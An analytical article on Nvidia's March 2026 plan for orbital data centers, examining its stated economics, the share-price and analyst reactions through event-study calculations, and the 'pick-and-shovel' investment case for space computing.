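# Investor and industry reaction to Nvidia's March 2026 plan for data centers in orbit

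## What Nvidia announced and what it said about the economics

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors behind much of the world's artificial intelligence. Its best-known product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does a very large number of calculations at once. Nvidia first sold GPUs to draw images in video games, and researchers later found that the same parallel arithmetic suits the neural networks that modern AI is built on. Nvidia's sales to data centers, the buildings where companies keep their servers, came to $194 billion in fiscal 2026, according to the official transcript of its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

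On March 16, 2026, Nvidia announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module at GTC, its annual spring conference in San Jose, California. The Space-1 module is a version of Vera Rubin, the company's newest AI computing platform, for satellites and data centers in orbit. Some investment commentators took the news as a reason to own Nvidia's shares, while some industry analysts dismissed the idea of data centers in space. Nvidia's own statements from February and March were more cautious than many of the comments on them.

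### Two kinds of computing in orbit

AI companies use GPUs first for training, which builds a model from large amounts of data, and then for inference, which runs the finished model to get answers, such as a chatbot's reply to a question. Training a large model uses thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange data. Inference requests can run separately, so a single satellite can do useful inference without a fast link to many others. In an April roundup by Network World (2026), Euwyn Poon, head of the Los Angeles startup Orbital, gave this as the reason the company is designing its satellites around inference.

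Edge computing in orbit means processing a satellite's data on board instead of sending it all to the ground. A satellite that photographs the Earth can collect far more data than its radio link can carry. With a computer on board, it can pick out the images that show a wildfire or a collapsed bridge and transmit only those. The customer pays for a faster answer and saves on transmission.

An orbital data center is one or more satellites carrying computers that run general computing work, including work sent up from Earth. Its owner would sell much the same service as data centers on the ground and would have to compete with them on price. The case for building one rests largely on sunlight. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a report from NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, describes near-continuous solar power in low Earth orbit as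 a possible alternative to straining the power grid on Earth.

An expensive computer in orbit may therefore make more sense for a company analyzing its own satellite images than for one running a chatbot. Nvidia's marketing does not clearly separate these uses. Its product page, *Space Computing*, defined orbital data centers as satellites with GPU-class hardware that process AI work in space "instead of sending raw data to Earth", which describes edge computing.

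### The February earnings call

On February 25, nineteen days before the announcement, Nvidia held its quarterly call with sell-side analysts, who work at banks and brokers and publish share forecasts and ratings for clients. Nvidia did not discuss space in its prepared remarks. One of the twelve analysts who asked questions, Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research, asked how feasible space data centers were and over what horizon, what the economics looked like, and how they might change.

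Huang answered that "the economics are poor today" but would improve over time. He said orbit has abundant energy and plenty of room for large solar panels. Heat is the harder problem. Although space is cold, it has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite needs radiators (panels that shed heat as infrared light), which Huang described as fairly large. He ruled out liquid cooling because it is too heavy and liable to freeze. Nvidia's large AI systems on the ground depend on liquid cooling, so on this account a space version would need a different thermal design from the systems customers were already ordering.

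According to the transcript, Huang said that heat can leave a computer in space only by conduction, which is wrong. Conduction can move heat through metal from a chip to a radiator, but the radiator can lose that heat to a vacuum only by radiation. Huang described this correctly three weeks later at GTC.

Huang spent the rest of his answer on imaging, which he called one of the best uses for GPUs in space. A satellite could combine views from different angles, sharpen them, remove noise, and ignore everything until something interesting appeared. Sending petabytes of pictures to Earth for the same processing would be harder. Chkaiban had asked about data centers, but the imaging application Huang recommended was edge computing. Huang gave no cost figure or date and did not explain what would improve the economics.

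Huang's admission still deserves weight because it ran against Nvidia's interest. He made it to the analysts who rate the company's shares, less than three weeks before presenting a product for this market. On the same call, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that every data center is short of power, and Huang said that customers' revenue therefore depends on how much computing they get from each watt. Investors later used this premise to argue for orbit, but neither Kress nor Huang proposed moving data centers there as the remedy.

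### The press release

In its March 16 release, Nvidia (2026) presented three products for use in orbit. Jetson Orin is a small, low-power computer for processing images and sensor data on board. IGX Thor is more powerful and more rugged. The Space-1 module is the largest of the three, and Nvidia described it as bringing data-center-class AI to orbit, with enough performance and memory to run large language models. A fourth product, a server GPU called the RTX PRO 6000, is used on the ground to analyze archives of satellite images.

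The release's only performance figure for the Space-1 module is that its Rubin GPU delivers "up to 25x more AI compute" for inference in space than an H100, a data center GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The H100 is a natural comparison because the startup Starcloud had put one into orbit in November 2025. But the figure compares single GPUs, so it doesn't measure the performance of the whole module. The later product page left out the H100 and gave the figure as "up to 25x more AI compute per GPU" without naming a baseline.

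Nvidia did not show how it arrived at 25, but the figure is probably the ratio of the Rubin GPU's rated peak speed to the H100's, with the Rubin working at lower precision. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia previews Vera Rubin Space-1 Module for orbital data centers* (2026) gives the Rubin's speed as 50 petaflops, or 50 million billion operations per second, in NVFP4, a format that stores each number in about 4 bits. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, and its rated peak in 8-bit arithmetic is about 2 petaflops, one twenty-fifth as much. Many models run well on 4-bit numbers, so the gain can be real, but it would be the same in a data center on the ground.

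An operator in orbit would need several other figures, and the first is power draw. Each kilowatt that the computers use takes solar panels to generate it and radiators to get rid of it as heat, and a rocket has to lift both. Roughly:

launch bill per GPU = power draw (kW) × mass per kilowatt (kg/kW) × launch cost ($/kg)

Mass per kilowatt here is the satellite's mass for each kilowatt delivered to its computers, and launch cost is the price of putting one kilogram into low Earth orbit. Nvidia's release gives no number for any of the three terms. If, for illustration, a Rubin GPU drew three times as much power as an H100, the 25-fold gain per chip would shrink to about eightfold per kilowatt. The release refers several times to environments constrained in size, weight and power, but it does not give the module's size, weight, power or price.

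Radiation is another gap, because charged particles in space can disturb a chip and corrupt its calculations. SiliconANGLE noted that Nvidia had not disclosed how many processors the module contains, but that an image behind Huang on stage appeared to show a pair of Vera Rubin chips, each combining two GPUs with one general-purpose processor. Two chips would allow lockstep, a technique common in spacecraft, in which both perform every calculation and compare results to catch errors. Two chips then do the work of one, which halves the useful output and so matters for the 25-fold figure. Nvidia has not confirmed that the module works this way. Many of its chips do have error-correcting memory, which automatically repairs some faults in stored data.

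The release names six companies as users of Nvidia's computing platforms for space missions, and five of their chief executives supplied quotations.

| Company | Business | Nvidia product named in its quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Aetherflux | Solar power and computing in space | Space-1 module |
| Axiom Space | Commercial space stations | No quotation |
| Kepler Communications | Data network of satellites | Jetson Orin |
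| Planet Labs | Daily images of the Earth | CorrDiff AI models, and Nvidia's platform in general |
| Sophia Space | Passively cooled computers for orbit | Jetson Orin |
| Starcloud | Orbital data centers | None |

Only Baiju Bhatt of Aetherflux mentioned the new Space-1 module, which he praised as AI "at the edge in orbit". Two companies mentioned Jetson Orin, which had been on the market since 2022. Philip Johnston of Starcloud came closest to describing a data center in the ordinary sense, with customers running both training and inference in space, but he did not tie that plan to a particular Nvidia product. The list is good evidence that space companies buy from Nvidia, but its only evidence of demand for the Space-1 module is Bhatt's endorsement, which did not come with an order.

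The release does not claim that computing would cost less in orbit than on the ground, or that orbit could relieve the shortage of electricity for AI. It mentions solar energy once, in Bhatt's quotation. Nvidia's earlier blog post, *How Starcloud Is Bringing Data Centers to Outer Space*, gave more space to the energy argument. It reported Starcloud's projection that energy would cost a tenth as much in orbit, and the company's plan for a 5-gigawatt orbital data center. Starcloud belongs to Nvidia's support program for startups.

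### The keynote

Huang spent 43 seconds of his GTC speech on the Space-1 module (Nvidia, 2026, transcript, 1:45:40 to 1:46:23), about half of one percent of the 2 hours, 18 minutes and 51 seconds he spoke. He also gave investors a $1 trillion outlook for orders. The film that opened the event included a line about Starcloud's satellite.

"I'll spend very little time on this," Huang began. He said Nvidia's chips were already used for imaging in satellites and its Thor computer was "radiation approved", but he did not say this about the new module. Nvidia would also build data centers in space in the future, he said, and was working with partners on a new computer for them. He called building them very complicated. Because space has no convection, only radiation, he said, "we have to figure out how to" cool the systems, and Nvidia had many good engineers working on the problem.

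When Nvidia's chief executive presented the product on stage, he acknowledged that its central engineering problem was unsolved. By December Nvidia had defined its own role more narrowly. On its current product page for space computing, Nvidia assigns the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch to partners and keeps the computing system for itself.

Just before the passage on space, Huang spent about five and a half minutes, far longer than on space itself, on electricity on the ground. Huang was introducing DSX, a set of tools for designing and running AI data centers, and complained about how much power these centers waste. Huang said better coordination of chips, cooling and the grid could yield a factor of two. If that estimate is right, Nvidia's customers could double the output of the power they already have without launching anything. This was an obvious place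 to present orbit as the near-term answer to the power shortage, but Huang moved on to the radiators instead.

### Availability and present uses

Jetson Orin, IGX Thor and the RTX PRO 6000 were on sale on the day of the announcement. The Space-1 module was to follow "at a later date", and Nvidia said in the legal notice at the foot of the release that it would offer many of its products on a "when-and-if-available basis". Such notices are routine for technology companies, but this one covered a product with no release date, price or full specification.

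Three days later, Chen Su, Nvidia's head of edge AI product marketing, gave a more definite date, saying the module would be available in 2027, according to Network World's *Nvidia joins push for data centers in space* (2026). At least one customer, Orbital, made plans on that basis. It announced in April that its first test satellite would carry Space-1 GPUs on a SpaceX rocket in April 2027, which would require Nvidia to deliver them well before the launch.

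The ground version of Vera Rubin was much further along. Kress had said in February that Nvidia had sent samples to customers that week and would start production shipments in the second half of the year. At GTC, Huang said that Microsoft already had a first rack running and that Nvidia's suppliers could build thousands of the systems a week. Nvidia has since reported racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Oracle and Nebius.

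It is unclear whether the 2027 date for the Space-1 module still stands. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a 72-GPU system for orbit that it designed with SpaceX. Nvidia's product page now lists Kyber Galaxy and no longer mentions the Space-1 module.

Network World had quoted an industry analyst's attack on orbital data centers. Su replied that customers were currently using Nvidia's chips in space for other work, saying "It is edge computing workloads." The examples were disaster recovery and weather forecasting. Su said raw images can take hours or days to reach the ground, while a satellite with a computer on board can report directly that a specific bridge is down. Su called Jetson Orin, whose design is three generations older than Vera Rubin's, the most popular GPU for space.

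Kepler Communications, one of the six partners, was already working near the border between edge computing and an orbital data center. It had ten satellites in orbit, connected by laser links and carrying 40 Jetson Orin modules in total, and on the day of Huang's speech it announced that it would sell processing on them as a service. Customers could spread a job across several satellites, much as they would across servers in a cloud data center. But the modules were small embedded computers, about four per satellite, and Kepler's statement in Nvidia's release was about a more modest use, managing and routing the data that passed through its own network.

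## How Nvidia's shares and Wall Street analysts responded

Nvidia's shares rose 1.6% on Monday, March 16, the day of the announcement, and fell 0.7% on Tuesday. According to daily prices from Stock Alarm, they closed at $180.25 on the Friday before and reached $188.88 during trading on Monday, a gain of 4.8%. They lost about two-thirds of that gain by Monday's close, finishing at $183.22, and closed at $181.93 on Tuesday.

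Associated Press' *US stocks climb to their best day since the Iran war began* (2026) put Monday's gain at 1.6%, while Asianet Newsable (2026) put it at 1.7%. The closing prices give a gain of 1.648%, which rounds to 1.6%. The higher figure probably comes from rounding twice, first to 1.65% and then to 1.7%.

Nvidia's shares were already up before Jensen Huang, its chief executive, began his keynote. The Motley Fool's *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Share Price and News* (2026) recorded a price of $184.11, up 2.1%, at 10:07 a.m. in New York, or 7:07 a.m. in San Jose. The shares closed at $183.22. Their jump to $188.88 came after the morning reading. DePorre (2026), in *Nvidia's $1 Trillion Projection Is Surprisingly Bad News for Investors*, linked the jump to Huang's new forecast of chip orders and wrote that selling followed almost immediately.

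### Separating Nvidia's move from the market's

Most shares rose that Monday, so part of Nvidia's gain had nothing to do with Nvidia. Economists separate the two with an event study, which measures what a piece of news did to a company's value. As MacKinlay (1997) explained in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, the method assumes that investors act rationally and that prices therefore reflect news at once. The economist picks a short window around the event, estimates the return the shares would have had without it, and subtracts:

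abnormal return = actual return − expected return

In the simplest version, the expected return is just the return of the whole market. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, rose 67.19 points to 6,699.38, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/16/2026* (2026). That is a gain of 1.013%, which leaves Nvidia with:

1.648% − 1.013% = 0.635 percentage points

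Nvidia was worth $4.38 trillion at Friday's close, according to The Motley Fool, so Monday's rise added about $72 billion to its market value. A gain in line with the index would have added $44 billion, which leaves an abnormal gain of $28 billion.

That $28 billion depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Technology shares did better than the market as a whole, with the S&P 500's technology sector up 1.39% according to ARY News' *Wall Street ends higher as traders return to AI stocks* (2026). Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's closest rival in AI chips, rose 1.65%, the same as Nvidia, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, March 16* (2026).

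Economists more often use a version called the market model, which accounts for how much a share usually moves when the index moves. They estimate this sensitivity, called beta, from several months of past returns. A share with a beta of 2 tends to rise 2% on a day when the market rises 1%. Nvidia's excess disappears at any beta above about 1.63. The last row of the table uses an illustrative beta of 2.

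| Benchmark for March 16 | Expected return | Nvidia's abnormal return | In market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.0% | +0.6 points | +$28 billion |
| S&P 500 technology sector | 1.4% | +0.3 points | +$11 billion |
| AMD | 1.6% | 0 | About zero |
| S&P 500, with a beta of 2 | 2.0% | −0.4 points | −$17 billion |

None of these benchmarks is ideal. Nvidia is a large part of both indexes, and the Associated Press called it the strongest single force lifting the S&P 500 that day, so subtracting an index's return also removes some of the effect of Nvidia's own news. AMD is an imperfect comparison because good news about demand for Nvidia's chips may also be good news for AMD's.

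Nvidia's abnormal return on March 16, 0.6% above the S&P 500, does not stand out from the stock's ordinary daily movement. Over the 37 trading days before GTC, Nvidia's daily returns had a standard deviation (their typical spread) of about 2.4%, or more than $100 billion of market value. On 13 of those days the shares moved further, up or down, than they did on March 16. Economists usually treat a result as more than chance only if it is about two standard deviations from zero, which here means a move of roughly 5%. A stricter test would use the spread of abnormal returns, which is normally smaller, but that spread would have to be less than a seventh as large as the 2.4% figure to change the conclusion.

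So the calculation can't show that investors ignored the Space-1 module. If they had thought it was worth $10 billion to Nvidia, the shares would have risen by about 41 cents, too little to distinguish from a normal day's price changes.

Nvidia's shares also showed no delayed gain over the full week, which would include trades by any investors who read about the module only after Monday's close. By Friday, March 20, the shares had fallen to $172.70, 4.2% below their level before the conference, while the S&P 500 had lost 1.9%. A full week also includes more unrelated news, so this underperformance is equally weak evidence of how investors viewed the space plan.

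### The order outlook

Even a large abnormal return would have been hard to attribute to the module, because Huang gave investors much bigger news in the same speech. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that he expected "at least" $1 trillion in revenue through 2027 from two generations of AI chips, the current Blackwell and its successor Vera Rubin. In October 2025 he had put orders at $500 billion through 2026.

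The $1 trillion total was double the previous one, but it also covered an extra year, and analysts had already raised their forecasts. Estimates of how far it exceeded those forecasts differ. DePorre put it only about 7% above Wall Street's expectations. Bank of America put those expectations at about $970 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *Wall Street Commentary GTC* (2026), which makes the total only 3% higher. JPMorgan saw at least $50 billion to $70 billion of extra data center revenue in 2026 and 2027, which is close to DePorre's estimate.

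These comparisons probably understate the good news somewhat. In its summary of the conference, Nvidia (2026) noted that the $1 trillion covered only Blackwell and Rubin, while some of the forecasts were for all data center sales. Even the smallest of these surprises was worth tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Nvidia gave no sales forecast for the module, which took up 43 seconds of the speech.

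Nvidia's management also said that about 60% of the orders came from the largest cloud companies, and the rest came from AI companies, smaller cloud providers, governments and industry. It did not list space as a category.

Oil prices also fell sharply that day, easing fears about the war in Iran, and the Associated Press named this as the main reason the market rose. Randewich and Cherian, in *US STOCKS-Wall Street ends higher as traders return to AI stocks*, gave more weight to AI companies. Foxconn, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, issued a strong revenue forecast, and Meta's shares jumped on a report of large job cuts to offset its spending on AI. Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI computing, rose 15% after signing a contract with Meta worth up to $27 billion.

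Nvidia's shares had done better after some earlier conferences. They gained just over 3% after GTC in both March 2024 and March 2025, but fell 2% after the October 2025 event, according to *Nvidia stock fails to rally after Huang's speech but analysts remain bullish* (Roshan, 2026).

Nvidia's shares fell 5.5% on February 26, the day after Huang told analysts that the economics of space data centers were poor. That call covered a whole quarter's results, so it would be unreasonable to blame the fall on one answer about space. It would be similarly unreasonable to credit Monday's gain to the module.

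### What the analysts wrote

Sell-side analysts explain their reasoning, so their notes could in principle reveal more than share prices can. Several news sites summarized the notes that banks and brokers sent to clients after the keynote. The table draws on PWS (2026), Phillips's *Wolfe Research: Nvidia's $1T Orders Guidance Is a Floor, Not a Ceiling* (2026), and the reports by Wallstreetcn, Asianet Newsable and Roshan. "Buy", "Overweight" and "Outperform" are different firms' terms for a recommendation to own the shares, and the target is the price the analyst expects them to reach.

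| Firm | Rating and target | Main points in the published summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs (James Schneider) | Buy, $250 | Orders ease the fear that customers' capital spending will peak in 2026; new inference hardware |
| Wolfe Research (Chris Caso) | Not given | $1 trillion is a floor, because customers are still placing orders for 2027 |
| Cantor Fitzgerald (C.J. Muse) | Overweight, $300 | Orders could mean 2027 earnings of about $15 a share, against a consensus of $10.69 |
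| JPMorgan (Harlan Sur) | Overweight, $265 | Revenue above consensus; new inference hardware |
| Wedbush (Dan Ives) | Outperform, $300 | The order figure is "a stunner"; demand for AI is accelerating |
| Bank of America | Not given | Orders roughly match forecasts; sales of stand-alone processors would be extra |
| Wells Fargo | Overweight, $265 | The order figure "beats the bogey" |
| UBS | Buy, $245 | Inference, infrastructure and robotics will drive growth |
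| Stifel (Ruben Roy) | Buy, $250 | Orders "validated rather than raised" existing estimates |

None of the published passages mentions space. The analysts wrote mostly about orders, followed by inference. Nvidia had a new inference product, a rack of chips based on technology from the startup Groq and designed to work alongside Vera Rubin to produce answers faster. Sur called the combination the most architecturally significant product announcement of the event.

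Goldman Sachs thought the Groq rack addressed the power bottlenecks at data centers, according to Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs Quick Commentary on Jensen Huang's GTC Speech* (2026). The bank credited the rack, working with Vera Rubin, with 35 times the output per watt of Blackwell. Supporters of orbital data centers point to the same shortage of electricity, but the remedy Goldman discussed was a more efficient machine on the ground, due to ship in the third quarter of 2026.

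Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang calls out "1 trillion," why is NVIDIA still struggling to rise?* (2026) collected other analysts' explanations for why the shares had barely moved. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research thought the order figure offered little upside over consensus and that Nvidia had become so large that fast growth was harder to sustain. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen wrote that investors in chip companies look for shares that can double, and that Nvidia would have to be worth about $9 trillion to do that. An enormous new market could help Nvidia grow that much, and some investors later described orbit as such a market, but neither Goldberg nor Buchalter mentioned it in the published passages.

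Analysts could easily have written about the Space-1 module without being quoted on it. Banks send full notes to paying clients, and journalists quote the few lines that suit a story, which that week was about the $1 trillion. Analysts also build their forecasts from prices, volumes and dates, and Nvidia had given them none for the module, so leaving it out of a forecast doesn't mean they had judged it worthless. Banks do study computing in orbit, and Deutsche Bank has published a cost model for it.

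The analysts' silence about the module is still weak evidence that it was not central to anyone's case for the shares. Asianet Newsable listed the module among six groups of announcements from the conference, so its reporter knew about it, yet none of the four firms quoted in the article discussed it. Bank of America did mention standalone sales of the Vera processor, which Nvidia expected to become a billion-dollar business. One billion dollars is about half a percent of Nvidia's data center sales in fiscal 2026, so the analysts were not writing only about the largest product lines.

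None of the summaries quotes Morningstar or New Street Research. New Street's view would have been especially useful because its analyst, Chkaiban, had raised the subject on the February call.

Analysts' ratings are weak evidence of how they viewed the announcement. Of the 57 analysts who covered Nvidia, 54 recommended buying the shares, with an average price target 46% above Monday's close. Because nearly all of them already recommended the shares, a new product could hardly have made the ratings more favorable.

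### Planet Labs

A smaller company's share price should show investors' reaction more clearly, because a deal too small to affect Nvidia's accounts could matter a great deal to a small partner. Of the six space companies named in Nvidia's release, only Planet Labs was publicly traded. On March 16 it also announced its own collaboration with Nvidia to build what it called an AI engine for planetary intelligence.

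Planet Labs closed at $24.79 on the Friday before, according to Stoculator's *Planet Labs PBC (PL) NYSE*. On Tuesday, March 17, it closed at $27.05, up 10% on the day, according to StockStory's *Why Is Planet Labs (PL) Stock Soaring Today* (2026). That gain implies a Monday close of about $24.60, so the shares dipped slightly on the day of both announcements, while the S&P 500 rose 1%.

StockStory attributed the jump partly to the Nvidia collaboration. It also cited Planet Labs' satellite images of damage from the war in Iran, which drew attention to the company's value for defense and intelligence, and investors buying ahead of its quarterly results. The shares were very volatile, with 61 moves of more than 5% in the previous year, or about one trading day in four. A 10% gain was large even for Planet Labs, but much less unusual than it would have been for Nvidia.

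Planet Labs' results had a far bigger effect on its shares. On Friday, March 20, they rose 25.56% to $33.85 after the company reported record revenue and an optimistic forecast, while the S&P 500 fell 1.5%, according to Yahoo Finance's *Stock Market Today, March 20*. These figures imply that the shares closed at about $26.96 on Thursday, still holding nearly all of Tuesday's gain. From the Friday before GTC to that Thursday, Planet Labs gained almost 9%, while Nvidia lost about 1% and the S&P 500 fell 0.4%.

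This is the best sign in the March prices that investors valued any of the space news. But the gain would also have lasted if Tuesday's buyers had guessed right about the results. The collaboration also aimed to turn satellite images into useful information in seconds instead of hours. If it did lift the shares, investors were paying for faster image analysis, a business Planet Labs already had, and we can infer very little about what they thought of data centers in orbit.

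The share-price reaction to Nvidia's next big space announcement, the Kyber Galaxy system on December 1, may also be hard to interpret. Nvidia made the announcement outside its annual conference, but by then its shares had fallen about 30% in six months and Huang was facing questions in Congress. Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space Than Sell Them to Gamers*, suspected that Nvidia deliberately timed the announcement to give discouraged investors something new to hope for.

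## The argument that Nvidia is a pick-and-shovel stock for space

Sell-side analysts did not discuss the Space-1 module in their published notes, but several columnists who write for individual investors treated it as a reason to own Nvidia's shares. They called Nvidia a pick-and-shovel stock, the stock of a company that sells tools to every competitor in a new market and so does not have to guess which will win. The term refers to the nineteenth-century gold rushes, when merchants could profit by selling tools to prospectors who never found gold.

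The Motley Fool, which publishes investment columns and sells stock recommendations, applied the idea to Nvidia and space on March 29, 2026, thirteen days after the announcement. It wrote that Nvidia "could be" a pick-and-shovel investment, and it listed hurdles. Nasdaq's website carried a copy with summary points that made a stronger claim, that the stock "is becoming" one, although the article on the same page still said "could be."

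Two columns followed on 24/7 Wall St., an investment news site. In *Nvidia Heads to the Final Frontier*, published on April 8, Duprey argued that Nvidia was in position to win a large share of the space economy. Duprey cited two Nvidia customers. Planet Labs had just reported that a Jetson Orin module on its Pelican-4 satellite had found the aircraft in a picture of an Australian airport within moments, without sending the raw image to Earth. Firefly Aerospace planned to put the same kind of module on its Elytra spacecraft to process pictures of the Moon from lunar orbit. Both are examples of edge computing. Duprey went on to discuss "future orbital clouds", but a small computer's ability to recognize an airplane is little evidence that a data center in orbit could compete with one on the ground.

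Frenette was more guarded a day later in *NVIDIA Chips are Going to Space. Could the Stock Be Next?*, writing that Nvidia had its picks and shovels ready but advising investors to temper their expectations because construction on the ground was still in its early stages. Frenette saw little enthusiasm for orbital data centers in Nvidia's share price, which fits the March price data, and did not expect that to change until the largest cloud companies began investing in them.

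The columns differ in tone, but the argument they share needs four premises:

1. Nvidia sells to all the companies that might run computers in orbit.
2. Those companies will need Nvidia's chips.
3. Their purchases will add to Nvidia's sales on the ground.
4. The market will be large.

A shovel seller avoids the risk of backing the wrong prospector, but still needs a gold rush.

### Nvidia's customers and its stakes in them

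Nvidia does sell to many customers. It named six space companies in its March release, and Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space* described the company as creating a supply chain for the technology companies and billionaires with plans for orbit.

*Standardized Orbital Compute Shifts Moat*, by the research firm Sacra, argues that once Aetherflux, Kepler, Sophia Space and Starcloud can all buy the same Nvidia module, none of them can stay ahead by having better hardware. They have to compete in other areas, such as cooling the chips, flying reliably, moving data to the ground and winning government customers. This fits the pick-and-shovel argument, since it favors Nvidia over its customers. It also carries a risk for Nvidia, because operators with no lasting advantage may earn thin profits and fail before they place a second order.

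Sacra also thought the launch validated demand, since Nvidia had named orbital data centers as a real product category. This point is weaker, because a supplier's product categories are evidence of what it hopes to sell.

However, Nvidia owns part of some of its customers, so it is not a neutral supplier. In August 2026 it disclosed that it held about 122.8 million shares in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, according to Fortune's *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares* (2026). At the June 30 closing price of $170.86, the shares were worth $20.98 billion. Nvidia has also invested in Starcloud, whose orbital data centers would compete with SpaceX's.

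Nvidia acquired its SpaceX stake indirectly, through an investment in Musk's AI company, xAI. SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares in February 2026 and went public in June. Reports of what Nvidia originally paid differ widely. Fortune carried Bloomberg's figure of up to $2 billion in 2025, while Duprey (2026), in *Nvidia's Secret $21 Billion SpaceX Windfall*, put it at $10 billion in January 2026. Duprey, who had made the pick-and-shovel case in April, now wrote that Nvidia, the seller of picks and shovels, had become a large shareholder in "the companies building the mines."

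Nvidia's stake in SpaceX equals only roughly 0.48% of Nvidia's $4.38 trillion market value before the March conference. The stake matters more to the pick-and-shovel argument than to shareholders' finances, because Nvidia now gains if one particular operator wins, and pick-and-shovel investors are trying to avoid that kind of exposure.

The stake also makes some of Nvidia's sales harder to interpret. According to Fortune, the 2025 financing ran through a special purpose vehicle, a company set up for a single deal, which would buy Nvidia's processors for xAI to use. An order is weaker evidence of demand when the supplier helps pay for it.

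Concentration among buyers may matter more than ownership. Frenette thought SpaceX would have a huge advantage as the first mover, and SpaceX also launches satellites for some of its would-be competitors. If it came to dominate computing in orbit, Nvidia would face one powerful buyer instead of many smaller ones, and that buyer could bargain over prices or develop its own chips.

### Rival chips

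Software is the best reason to expect operators to choose Nvidia. Programmers write much of the world's AI code with CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for general computing on its GPUs, and CUDA programs do not run directly on other companies' chips. Duprey argued that developers who already use CUDA on the ground will stay with Nvidia when they move to space. AMD sells competing accelerators, but on this view a satellite company would have to rewrite and retest its software to use them. Planet Labs and Firefly can run their own models on a Jetson without designing a custom chip.

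This argument is weaker for large companies that design their own chips than for small ones that buy them. Google has its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and plans to fly TPUs on Planet Labs satellites in Project Suncatcher. Planet Labs is also one of the six companies in Nvidia's release. Google already has the software to run its models on TPUs, so it has no reason to buy Nvidia chips for their CUDA software. SpaceX also plans its own chips.

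SpaceX is committed to Nvidia for now. Duprey reported in August that Musk had confirmed SpaceX would build its AI data centers exclusively on Vera Rubin. Nvidia announced the same month that SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites would use an adapted version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, its 72-GPU system for data centers on the ground. But Nvidia's statement covered the "first-generation" satellite. SpaceX could buy Nvidia's chips for the first satellites and switch to its own for the much larger number that would follow.

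Buyers may also want different qualities in a chip for orbit. On the ground, a company may accept a less efficient processor because its programmers know how to use it. In orbit, each extra watt adds to the launch cost, so a chip that does a narrow job with little power is worth more. Inference is narrower than training, and engineers can convert many finished models to run on other hardware, so CUDA is probably less of a reason to stay with Nvidia for a satellite operator that only runs inference than for a laboratory developing new models. Nvidia could still win on efficiency, but it would be competing with chips that their owners had designed for this purpose.

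### Extra sales or replaced sales

A GPU that Nvidia sells for orbit may replace one it would have sold for use on the ground, depending on what is in short supply.

If chips are scarce, orders for orbital data centers add little to Nvidia's sales. Kyber Galaxy, the system that Nvidia announced with SpaceX in December, uses Vera Rubin chips, which customers on the ground also want. Tangermann complained that Nvidia would sooner launch its GPUs than sell them to gamers, and GPUs sent to orbit are equally unavailable to cloud companies. As long as customers on Earth will buy every GPU Nvidia can make, sending some to orbit doesn't increase the number it sells. Nvidia would gain only if it could charge more for the space version.

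Orbital data centers could reduce Nvidia's sales if buyers have limited money. Suppose a company has $10 billion to spend, and everything except the chips and servers takes 40% of a data center's budget on the ground but 60% in orbit. The company would buy $6 billion of chips and servers for the ground but only $4 billion for orbit, because satellites and launches would take the rest. The percentages are illustrative, but any operator with a fixed budget would spend less on chips and servers in orbit if other costs took a larger share there.

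Orbital sales add to Nvidia's total sales when electricity is the limit. A customer with money for more GPUs but no power to run them on Earth might buy them for orbit. Nvidia's chief financial officer described this situation in February, when she said every data center was short of power. The pick-and-shovel argument therefore depends on a separate claim, that data centers on Earth will run out of electricity before Nvidia runs out of chips.

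Sacra doubted that operators had reached that point, writing that "the real substitute is still Earth." CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, advertised 43 data centers and more than 3.1 gigawatts of contracted power. Crusoe, which builds data centers and their power supply, marketed more than 20 gigawatts of energy projects in development, though some of these will fail. Sacra concluded that, with so much capacity on offer on the ground, companies in space need work that is uniquely better done in orbit, usually processing data before a satellite sends it down.

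Edge computing on satellites is the clearest case of space adding to Nvidia's sales, because a GPU on the ground could not do the same job. But the Jetson modules that satellite operators buy for it are the smallest of Nvidia's space products.

### The $1.8 trillion forecast

To support the claim that the market will be large, Duprey cited a forecast that the space economy will grow from $630 billion in 2023 to $1.8 trillion in 2035. The Motley Fool used the same forecast in a sales e-mail, archived in July 2026, to promote the stock of a company about one-hundredth the size of Nvidia.

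The number comes from *Space*, a report that the World Economic Forum wrote with the consulting firm McKinsey in April 2024, almost two years before Nvidia's announcement. The report divides the space economy into two parts. The "backbone", forecast to be worth $755 billion in 2035, is the revenue of companies and agencies that provide space hardware and services, including satellite television and navigation receivers. The "reach", forecast at $1,035 billion, is the revenue that other industries earn with the help of space technology.

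McKinsey's *Space* gives Uber as an example of reach. Ride-hailing apps need satellite positioning to match drivers with passengers, so the forecast counts all of the apps' revenue, but not the full price of the trips. For food delivery, it likewise counts the apps' revenue but not the value of the meals.

| Part of the forecast | 2023 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Food and grocery delivery apps | $100 billion | $334 billion |
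| Ride-hailing apps | $61 billion | $300 billion |
| Commercial launch | $13 billion | $32 billion |
| Commercial satellites | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| Commercial Earth observation data and services | $2 billion | $9 billion |

Delivery and ride-hailing apps make up $634 billion, or 35%, of the projected space economy in 2035. Duprey wrote that Nvidia's Jetson and Vera Rubin platforms fit directly into both the "backbone" and "reach" categories. Nvidia may well sell GPUs to Uber, but those GPUs would be in ordinary data centers, and Uber would need them even if there were no computers in orbit. Commercial Earth observation, the business closest to Nvidia's present space customers, accounts for $9 billion.

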